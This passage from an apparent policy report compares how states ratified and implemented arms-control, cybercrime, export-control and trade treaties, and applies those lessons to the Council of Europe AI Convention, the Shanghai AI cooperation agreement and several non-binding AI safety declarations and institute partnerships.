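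Many other governments joined first and legislated slowly, if at all. Eighteen months after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, only 40 of its 119 parties had told the OPCW what measures they had taken. Of the laws its staff had reviewed, 26 seemed comprehensive enough to work. Sims (2003) complained in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* that by early 2003 just 42 parties, or 28 per cent, had laws covering all the key areas. By 31 July 2025, 130 of 193 parties had such laws, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had partial laws. The remaining 27 had passed or reported nothing, although 25 of them had told the OPCW about a draft law.

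Governments report these figures themselves, and several admit they lack a full picture of their own legislation. Article VII also requires each party to name a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW, which a government can usually do without asking parliament. By 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, every party except Somalia had named one, while about two-thirds had met the duties that required a full set of laws.

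Changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals caused a further delay. In November 2019 the parties decided to add new nerve agents, including the Novichok type, to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list. The change bound every party on 7 June 2020 without new ratification, but how soon it entered national law depended on how each country's act was drafted. An act that refers to the convention's schedules takes in each change automatically, whereas an act that copies them out usually needs amending. By July 2025 the change had taken effect in the law of 82 parties, and 12 more were working on it. The other 99 had either done nothing or not told the OPCW. An AI agreement that listed dangerous capabilities, or set a threshold of computing power, would face the same problem each time its members revised the list or threshold.

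Countries could base their laws on sample texts. The convention's preparatory commission circulated a model act in 1996, and OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) contains sample clauses, including one that restricts production of Schedule 1 chemicals to licensed facilities and one that makes obstructing inspectors an offence. Legislators also borrowed from one another. According to Sims, British campaigners cited the Australian and Canadian acts when they successfully argued that the British act should bind government officials as well as private citizens.

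### The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty also open to countries outside Europe, requires its parties to criminalize acts such as breaking into a computer system. They must also give their police powers such as ordering the rapid preservation of stored data, and help each other with investigations and extradition. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 8 November 2001, and it entered into force on 1 July 2004, according to *Cybercrime* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

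Japan signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime on 23 November 2001, the day it opened for signature, but did not become bound by it until 2012. WIPO's treaty database entry, *Contracting Parties/Signatories Convention on Cybercrime Japan*, gives 3 July 2012 as the date of acceptance. The Diet had approved the convention in 2004, but the bill to carry it out stalled, largely because the government had combined it with a bitterly disputed new offence of conspiracy. The Diet did not pass the computer crime provisions until June 2011, after ministers had separated them from the conspiracy offence. They became Act No. 74 of 2011, which the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2012* (2012) identifies as the domestic law for the convention. The act made it a crime to create or supply a computer virus without good reason (punishable by up to three years in prison) and to attempt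 to interfere with a computer system, as the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention* describes. It also widened police access to email logs, over the objections of privacy advocates.

The United Kingdom signed on the same day as Japan and ratified in 2011. Parliament had amended the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in 2006 to add an offence of making or supplying hacking tools and to raise some penalties. Canada also signed on the opening day but did not ratify until 2015. Several Canadian bills that would have given police new powers over online data failed, one of them after a public outcry about privacy. In 2014 Parliament passed the Protecting Canadians from Online Crime Act, which let police demand that a company preserve data. Australia never signed the convention. It acceded a few months after passing its Cybercrime Legislation Amendment Act in 2012, by which time Britain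 and Japan had already joined.

The United States ratified in 2006 without an implementing act because its law already provided the offences and police powers that the convention required. The US Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators present, a stricter rule than any in Britain or Canada, yet the United States joined years before both.

In Canada and Japan, the hard part was passing the domestic bill. Few people in either country objected to outlawing hacking, but the bills also gave police new ways to look at people's data. Opposition to one provision of an AI bill, such as a regulator's right to see a company's unreleased models, might similarly delay uncontroversial duties in the same bill.

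The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Ireland signed in 2002 but is still not a party. The Second Additional Protocol, on obtaining electronic evidence from other countries, has progressed more slowly. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. By December 2025, 52 states had signed it and two had ratified it, although between 30 and 40 were changing their laws to fit it, according to *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* by CADE, a civil-society alliance on digital policy.

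### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) whose export each member should control. The arrangement is non-binding, and each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Yet an exporter who ships a listed machine without a licence can go to prison, because national law requires one.

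The arrangement works this way because most members already had licensing acts when they joined, many of them from the Cold War, when Western governments coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. These acts let ministers decide which goods need a licence. British ministers now do so by order under the Export Control Act 2002. Japan's government issues orders under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which it used in July 2023 to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment without new legislation from the Diet.

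In the EU, export controls fall largely under trade policy, an exclusive EU competence, and a 2021 regulation sets a common list of dual-use goods for all 27 member states. When Wassenaar's members change their list, the European Commission amends the EU list through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union have two months to object, and can extend that period. If neither objects, the new list applies directly in every member state without a vote in any national parliament, and national authorities issue the licences.

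Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a change. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that others have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. Several governments responded by acting under their own laws. In 2024 Britain, Japan and the United States each added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to their national lists, and in September 2025 the European Commission added a similar set to the EU's. Governments with licensing acts could therefore coordinate even when Wassenaar's members could not agree, though non-members and members that disagreed had no duty to follow.

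### The Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement

The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework is a group of 14 countries that the United States brought together in 2022. Ministers signed its binding supply chain agreement in San Francisco on 14 November 2023. The agreement was to enter into force 30 days after five states had deposited their instruments, according to the *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Agreement Relating to Supply Chain Resilience* (2024), a status list for the treaty. Fiji, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States did so, and it took effect on 24 February 2024, 102 days after signature.

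The agreement places few obligations on its members and none directly on companies. The Japan Times (2024) said it lets members help one another obtain critical goods when a crisis such as a pandemic disrupts supply. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an American trade law firm, listed the first deadlines: governments had to name representatives to three joint bodies by 25 March, choose the chairs by 24 April, and tell each other within 120 days which sectors and goods they considered critical. They also had to write guidelines for handling reports of labour rights problems at particular factories. Officials could do all of this with their existing staff and powers.

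The five governments announced that they had completed their "domestic processes" (the phrase used by METI, Japan's economy ministry) but did not describe them. The likely procedures are fairly clear from each country's rules and the timing.

| | Probable procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Cabinet decision, no Diet vote | The duties fit within existing law and budgets, and the Diet sat for only the first month of the ten weeks available |
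| **Singapore** | Cabinet decision | No rule requires a vote in parliament |
| **India** | Cabinet decision | The agreement does not restrict citizens' rights or change the law |
| **United States** | Executive agreement | The Senate did not vote on it as a treaty |
| **Fiji** | Vote in parliament | The constitution makes a treaty binding only after parliament approves it |

Fiji is an exception, since its parliament apparently approved the agreement in about ten weeks. A required vote can be quick when the agreement imposes only light obligations and nobody opposes it. In the United States, some senators had complained that the administration was bypassing Congress on the whole framework, but they had no vote that could stop this part of it.

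The low threshold for entry into force mattered as much as the light duties. By June 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, South Korea had joined the first five parties, and Thailand and Malaysia had deposited their instruments. The other six of the fourteen signatories, including Australia and New Zealand, were still completing their procedures, so the agreement would not have been in force if it had required all fourteen.

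The group repeated this with agreements on clean energy and on tax and corruption. Ministers signed them in June 2024, according to *IPEF Pillars and Agreements* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, and they took effect that October. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the speed, although the same officials dealt with much the same partners each time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a different method in its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model text that gives its inspectors wider access. Each state concludes its own protocol with the agency, so none has to wait for another. Under Article 17, a protocol can enter into force either on signature or on the day the agency receives written notice that the state has met its "statutory and/or constitutional requirements". A state can also apply the protocol provisionally before then.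 Article 17 suits states with very different constitutions, but it sets no deadline. The United States signed its protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009, after Congress had passed an implementing act.

### What carries over to AI

The duties in the Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement resemble what AI safety institutes already do together, so a binding agreement on joint meetings, named contacts and shared test methods could probably take effect within months. It would not require developers to do anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for an agreement that would bind them, and willing governments took one to four years just to ratify it, even though the dangers were obvious.

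Governments carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention could build on existing regulation. Most industrial countries already had factory inspectors, rules on hazardous substances and customs officers who checked cargo. Australia's act still had to create a Chemical Weapons Convention Office, a controller of permits and a corps of national inspectors (Australian Government 1994). For AI models, many states have no regulator with powers over developers, and none of the non-EU jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied requires evaluations. Before such a country could carry out a testing duty, its parliament would have to decide who should regulate, with what powers, and who would pay.

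Existing export law could cover part of an AI agreement. Licensing acts often apply to software and technical data as well as machines, so a minister might be able to restrict the export of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) by adding them to the list of controlled items. But those acts apply only when something leaves the country, so they would not let a minister require a safety test before a company released a model at home, or a report after an accident.

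Many middle powers would also have difficulty regulating frontier models because companies train most of them in the United States or China. Chemical regulators seldom had this problem, since the plants they had to inspect were in their own country. A Kenyan or Norwegian act could punish a local developer, but to influence a foreign one it would probably have to set conditions for offering the model to local customers. Enforcing those conditions against a company with no local office would be harder than sending inspectors to a factory.

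Inspections could also expose trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues point out that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information. AI developers guard their weights and training methods at least as closely, so a statute that let foreign inspectors see them would need strict confidentiality rules. Legislators have dealt with this problem before. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such rules, and 127 of its parties reported in 2025 that they had full legal provisions to protect confidential information.

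The way lists are drafted is easier to copy. If an implementing act lets ministers or a regulator revise a technical threshold, the country can keep up with the group's later decisions without passing another bill. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission use delegated acts to change the computing threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models. Legislators may resist handing over that power, because a lower threshold would bring more companies under the law without a vote. A parliament could require its own consent to any change, but each revision would then have to wait for a vote.

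## What has become of the binding AI treaties

Two multilateral treaties now deal specifically with AI. The AI Convention sets rules on how governments, and in some cases companies, may use AI. The agreement that 29 states signed in Shanghai in July 2026 creates an organisation for cooperation on AI. Few signatories have ratified either treaty.

The AI Convention is the closest thing to an experiment on why some countries join sooner than others. Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States signed the same text within seven months of one another but have very different rules for approving treaties. The comparison is imperfect because governments chose whether to sign, and two years is a short time for a treaty that may need new laws.

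### What the AI Convention requires

The Convention covers AI systems from design to retirement. The Council of Europe lists seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. More specifically, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Anyone whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to learn enough about it to challenge a decision, and to complain to a competent authority. Parties must also ensure that someone assesses the risks to human rights and democracy, repeats the assessment over time and acts on the results.

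If a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, a rejected applicant should be able to find out enough to contest the result and complain to an office with the power to act. In many countries, administrative and data protection law already provide some of this. Many of the Convention's articles oblige a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state that already has suitable law only has to keep it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, points out that the Convention applies existing rights to AI and creates no new ones.

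The Convention has wide exclusions for defence, national security and research. It covers research and development only where testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a frontier model largely outside the Convention's scope, and the Convention imposes no duty to test such models for dangerous capabilities or to report incidents.

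The United States had wanted the Convention to cover national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials reasoned that states with poor human rights records, such as China, could then join only by accepting limits on their security agencies. The European Commission could not agree, because the EU's member states had given it no mandate to negotiate on national security.

The negotiators also disagreed about whether the Convention should cover private companies. The EU wanted to cover them by default, with a right to opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only on the public sector and on companies acting for it, a position that Canada, Japan and Britain supported. Congress had not passed a general AI law, so the Biden administration could promise only what it could carry out under existing law.

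The result was Article 3(1)(b), which requires every party to address the risks from private companies' use of AI. A party can either apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the Convention's purpose. It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. The wording let the United States sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

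Only three signatories had made this declaration by late October 2026, according to the Treaty Database. The EU will apply the Convention to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply it to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. Norway's option almost certainly requires a statute, because a company has no duty to explain an AI decision to a customer unless domestic law creates one. Ukraine's option leaves more room for guidance, voluntary codes and existing laws.

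### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

On 23 October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories, ten of which had signed on the opening day. States were still signing in 2026, including Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania. Only the EU had ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, which logs each change, shows no ratification by a state.

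The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe. Fifteen of the twenty states that have signed are members, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Three months must pass after the last necessary ratification, and the Convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If that ratification came in mid-January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May.

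The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which had the same threshold for entry into force as the Council of Europe's AI convention, had four ratifications at the same age. The first five countries to ratify it were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All but Albania are now in the EU, which ratified the AI convention on behalf of its 27 members, so many of the small European countries that used to ratify such treaties first no longer count separately.

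Some websites report ratifications that never happened. Werner (2024) updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* in August 2025 to claim that Britain, France, Norway and Moldova had ratified the Convention and that it would enter into force that November. None of the four has ratified, and France has not signed. The Council of Europe, which keeps the Convention's official records as its depositary, lists the EU as the only party.

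### Why the other signatories have not ratified

Approval rules have not decided who joined first. Israel, Britain and Canada did not lead, although none of them requires the legislature to vote in favour.

| | Signed | Consent needed at home | Declared choice on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Israel** | 5 September 2024 | The government's | None yet |
| **United Kingdom** | 5 September 2024 | 21 sitting days without objection | None yet |
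| **Norway** | 5 September 2024 | The Storting's | Apply the Convention to them |
| **United States** | 5 September 2024 | Depends on the type of agreement | None yet |
| **Canada** | 11 February 2025 | The cabinet's, after 21 sitting days in the Commons | None yet |
| **Japan** | 11 February 2025 | Probably the Diet's | None yet |
| **Switzerland** | 27 March 2025 | The Federal Assembly's, and perhaps the voters' | None yet |
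| **Ukraine** | 15 May 2025 | Parliament's | Other appropriate measures |

The treaty records give dates but not reasons, so for most of these countries the cause of the delay has to be inferred from domestic law and politics.

Switzerland is the clearest case of a legal obstacle to ratification. On 12 February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Convention and to change Swiss law where necessary. It asked the justice ministry to draft a law by the end of 2026 covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. Consultations on Swiss draft laws normally last at least three months. The government must then revise the text and win a vote in both chambers of parliament, and opponents may demand a referendum. Ratification before 2028 therefore looks unlikely.

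Norway probably also has a legal reason to wait. It belongs to the European Economic Area, through which it adopts most single-market law, and in June 2025 its government published a draft act to bring the AI Act into Norwegian law. That act would impose most of the duties on companies that Norway promised in its declaration, so ministers have little reason to ask for the Storting's consent before the act is ready.

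Other European signatories may be waiting for the same law. Iceland and Liechtenstein are also in the European Economic Area, and seven signatories, including Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act before joining. The AI Act would serve as an implementing statute in these countries once they passed it. Ukraine's digital ministry planned to prepare companies with voluntary tools before legislating, which fits the country's choice of other appropriate measures. Either that policy or the war could explain Ukraine's delay.

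In Britain, the legal and political causes of the delay in ratification are hard to separate. When the government signed, it said that the treaty would strengthen existing laws once it took effect, and that ministers would work with regulators, the devolved governments and local councils. British law may have at least one gap. Data protection law gives people specific safeguards, including a right to human intervention, against significant decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement, but the Convention also covers decisions that people base substantially on an AI system's output. Courts can already review what public bodies do, so ministers might close the gap in the public sector with guidance, or they might decide that they need an act. A government in a hurry could have settled that question within two years, which suggests, but does not prove, that ratification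 has been a low priority.

Canada signed five weeks after its own AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The bill would have regulated companies, but Canada could still ratify by choosing other measures for them. In the public sector, a federal directive already requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and to give people notice and a way to appeal. The directive does not cover the provinces, which run most hospitals, schools and police forces.

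Article 33 of the Convention, a federal-state clause, would let Canada join for its federal departments first. Canada has not done so, possibly because of the government's policy of seeking provincial support, doubts about regulating AI, or other priorities, none of which is a constitutional bar.

Japan's position is similar. The Diet would probably have to approve the Convention, because it obliges its parties to keep certain remedies in their law, which falls under the first of the Ohira principles. In May 2025 the Diet passed an act to promote AI, which contains no penalties for companies. The act does not give individuals the means to challenge AI decisions, so other laws would have to provide them. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets treaties and bills, would have to decide whether they already do, and the delay alone does not show what it would conclude.

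Approval rules cannot explain Israel's delay. Its government's policy has been to leave AI to each sector's existing regulators. Israel could keep that policy under the Convention by choosing other measures for companies, so the remaining legal work would mainly concern public bodies.

In the United States, politics is the main obstacle to ratification. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. A lack of legal power is a weak explanation, because federal agencies already have instructions covering much of what the Convention would require of them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test and assess AI systems that have a high impact on people, and to offer those affected a way to appeal.

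The American case also shows that a flexible clause can remove one obstacle to ratification without giving governments a reason to ratify quickly. Negotiators wrote the private-sector clause largely so that the United States could join without a new act of Congress. The clause secured the American signature, but the government then changed, and the United States has not ratified. Canada, Japan and Britain had wanted the same flexibility, and they have not ratified either.

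One incentive to ratify may grow over time. The Conference of the Parties will write its own rules of procedure after the Convention enters into force, and Hoxtell expects states that ratify early to shape its role. Some people interviewed for the study thought a few important ratifications could lead other governments to follow, because they would want a say in its decisions.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

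China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 but did not win formal approval for it that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and ten African states.

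China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation on AI and its safe and fair development. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, the agreement sets out the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedure and membership rules. Training and technical cooperation for developing countries come first among the organisation's tasks. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

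None of this imposes a duty on AI developers. Xinhua reported that membership would not bring "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. A standard the organisation adopted would bind companies only if a member country wrote it into its own law.

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). One of them, Georgia, had also signed the AI Convention on its opening day. Xinhua reported that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

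China was the first to ratify. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, approved the agreement on 6 November, 113 days after the signing. The published decision is a single sentence. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws the committee passed at the same meeting, on subjects from water to Antarctica, and mentions no law to implement the agreement.

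Russia followed within two weeks. Prime minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a resolution accepting the agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. The Russian parliament did not vote on it. Russian law requires a vote if an agreement changes federal law, gives an organisation some of the state's powers or makes that organisation's decisions binding on Russia. The use of a government resolution suggests that Russian officials thought the agreement did none of these things.

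The Chinese government has not said in its announcements how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. China already calls the signatories founding members, but on 9 November its spokesperson still spoke of preparing to set up the organisation, which will not legally exist until the agreement is in force.

### What joining an organisation requires at home

A state that joins an international organisation usually has to pay its share of the budget and give the organisation and its staff the domestic legal standing they need to work.

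The second task can involve domestic law, because an organisation needs legal personality to sign contracts and own property, and it normally receives immunity from lawsuits and exemption from tax. Usually only a statute can take away a citizen's right to sue or grant a tax exemption. Many countries passed a general act decades ago that covers this. Britain's International Organisations Act 1968 lets ministers grant these privileges by order, and Canada and Australia have similar acts. In these countries, joining another organisation takes an order or regulation rather than a new statute. Most of the burden falls on the country that hosts the offices and staff, which for this organisation is China.

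Financial contributions are seldom a legal problem, because they can come out of a ministry's budget, which parliament already votes on each year. However, a large or permanent commitment may trigger approval rules in countries such as Japan and Switzerland.

Regulating companies is harder because few countries have a comparable standing act for AI.

Approval can be the harder step when a country is joining an international organisation, because South Korea, France and Switzerland have special approval rules for this. A technical agreement between safety institutes might avoid those rules, but might not if it set up a joint organisation with its own budget and staff.

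Some signatories to the Shanghai agreement will also take longer than others to join. In Indonesia, the president can approve many treaties by regulation, but treaties on subjects such as defence, sovereignty and human rights need an act of parliament. Brazil's constitution requires Congress to approve treaties that place a serious burden on the nation's assets, and Congress usually votes on agreements to join an organisation. Brazil may therefore take much longer than Indonesia to join, although joining would not require either country to regulate companies.

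The Shanghai agreement received two acceptances in four months, while the AI Convention received none in its first four. This comparison makes support for the Shanghai agreement look broader than it is, because one acceptance came from the state that proposed it and the other from a close partner. Neither government faces a legislature likely to refuse. China also offered developing countries benefits in return for joining. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 research projects, along with training and cooperation centres. Such help may encourage ratification, as it did with the environmental treaties that Spilker and Koubi studied.

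## AI declarations and institute agreements that needed no statute

In two years, only one party has ratified the AI Convention, while governments have joined several non-binding AI texts on the day they signed them. Some of the lists are still open, so the table dates the counts that changed.

| | Launched or signed | Who had joined |
|---|---|---|
| **International network of AI safety institutes** | November 2024 | Ten founding members |
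| **Pax Silica Declaration** | December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 |
| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models** | 21 September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission on 22 September |
| **UK–Canada AI security partnership** | 13 October 2026 | Two governments |
| **Paris Declaration on AI safety and security** | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on 10 November |
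| **UK–Norway statement of intent on AI** | 12 November 2026 | Two governments |

No parliament had to approve these declarations and institute agreements, because they are not binding and only binding agreements need approval. Whether a government can keep its promises without a new statute depends on the wording. Most of the sentences state an aim, rely on existing offices, or leave the work to companies. A few would need a statute if they appeared in a treaty.

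### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September 2026. By then, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to a Finnish-language press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined.

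The first of the Call's three requests is for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. The second is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise. The third is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The second request applies to the signatories themselves, but it has no deadline, and a government could satisfy it by attending more meetings.

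The Call's request for mandatory testing is the one that would need a statute. Leaders could sign the Call without one because it asks companies to develop the testing protocols and doesn't specify who would make the tests mandatory. Developers can test voluntarily, but only a legislature can require every developer in the country to do so. If a binding agreement required testing, Germany and Spain could rely on the evaluation duties in the EU's AI Act, while Canada and Kenya would probably have to pass laws first. Verification would also need a statute if it meant letting foreign inspectors into a company, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

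### The Paris Declaration

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November, with about 50 participants, many of them on video. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has ten companies, four civil-society groups and the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The copy that Government.nl posted the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

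The official copies also differ by one word. All stress the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", and the Canadian copy does not. A treaty's depositary would hold one authentic text, but no legal obligation depends on the word here, so the signatories could leave the difference unresolved.

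Much of the declaration concerns work that government institutes can already do. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, "building on existing frameworks", focusing particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. An institute needs no new powers to publish its own findings, though it would need them to force an unwilling developer to hand over a model.

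Developers have made commitments of their own. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support outside evaluation where appropriate and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", and to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. A company can keep promises about its own models without any change in the law. But these promises cover only the companies that signed, and no regulator gains the power to enforce them.

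The wording on incident reporting is the weakest. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government can comply by holding a discussion and deciding that no mechanism is needed.

### Sentences in the Paris text that would need a statute

The most demanding sentence commits the signatories to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. If this were in a treaty, each government would have a duty to the others to ensure that every developer in its territory complied, including those that did not come to Paris. It would need an authority that could inspect, give orders and impose fines. Finland, France and the Netherlands have much of this enforcement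 system through the AI Act, but Canada and Norway do not yet. Even the EU might have to amend its law, since the standards would apply "across the model lifecycle", including the research stage that the AI Act largely exempts.

Governments also commit to offering confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A ministry can set up a secure mailbox with existing staff, but it needs a statute to stop a developer from dismissing an engineer who used the mailbox or suing them for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

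Several signatories already have whistleblower laws, but these may not cover the cases the declaration is meant to address. The EU's directive and Japan's act mainly protect people who report breaches of the law, so an employee who reports a dangerous model that breaks no rule might have no protection. British law covers more of these cases because it also protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety. In Canada, the provinces would have to legislate too.

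In a third sentence, on liability, governments "recognize the need to ensure" that the law makes clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Governments can recognise a need without legislating, but they would probably have to legislate to meet it. Liability is also contentious. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 after governments and Parliament had failed to agree on it.

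### Agreements between AI safety institutes

The British and American institutes made the first institute agreement in April 2024, when they pledged to run joint tests and share evaluation datasets. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes that partnership as a model for others, such as the memorandum Singapore signed with Britain that November.

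Canada and Britain announced their first AI partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers technical standards, information sharing, and cooperation between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute. The two governments will "collaborate" on standards that work in both countries. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They will hold regular exchanges on models' capabilities and on evaluation methods, but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

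Both institutes and the intelligence channels existed before the partnership, so ministers needed no new powers. The arrangement is limited by what developers let the institutes see. Before Canada could make a binding promise to pass on test results for every frontier model sold there, it would need a law requiring developers to submit their models. Both countries would also need to check that their confidentiality rules allowed officials to share trade secrets abroad.

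The United Kingdom and Norway were more explicit about the legal status of their agreement. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ends by stating that it creates no rights or obligations "under international or domestic law". Cooperation depends on each side's laws, policies and available resources. The statement calls the governments "Participants", whereas a treaty would normally call them "Parties". The two ministers "committed to explore" cooperation on computing infrastructure, model testing and AI for defence. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the governments aim to follow the statement with a memorandum of understanding. If the memorandum is also non-binding, Norway's government will not need the Storting's consent for it either.

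The wider network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories "recognize the role" it can play in making test results comparable. The network has no founding treaty, unlike the organisation China is setting up in Shanghai. Members take part through their own institutes and pay for their own work, so no legislature had to approve a membership fee or grant immunity to an international staff.

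### Pax Silica

The US-led Pax Silica Declaration concerns the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed it in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. Norway joined when its ambassador in Washington signed, according to GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*.

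Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). In it, governments "recognize" the importance of supply chains, "encourage" partnerships and "seek" trusted networks. At their firmest, they "intend" to strengthen cooperation, with complementary measures "as appropriate". On protecting sensitive technologies, they refer to enforcing their "respective policies", which lets each country rely on its existing export controls and investment rules. A binding duty to improve investment security would require any government without a law on screening foreign investments to pass one.

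*Pax Silica*, an analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, treats the declaration as a signal to the rest of the world and concludes that it introduces no new semiconductor policies. ITIF's timeline, however, lists new agreements and investment initiatives that followed the declaration. The two accounts are compatible, since governments can use a declaration to organise projects they already had the power to pursue.

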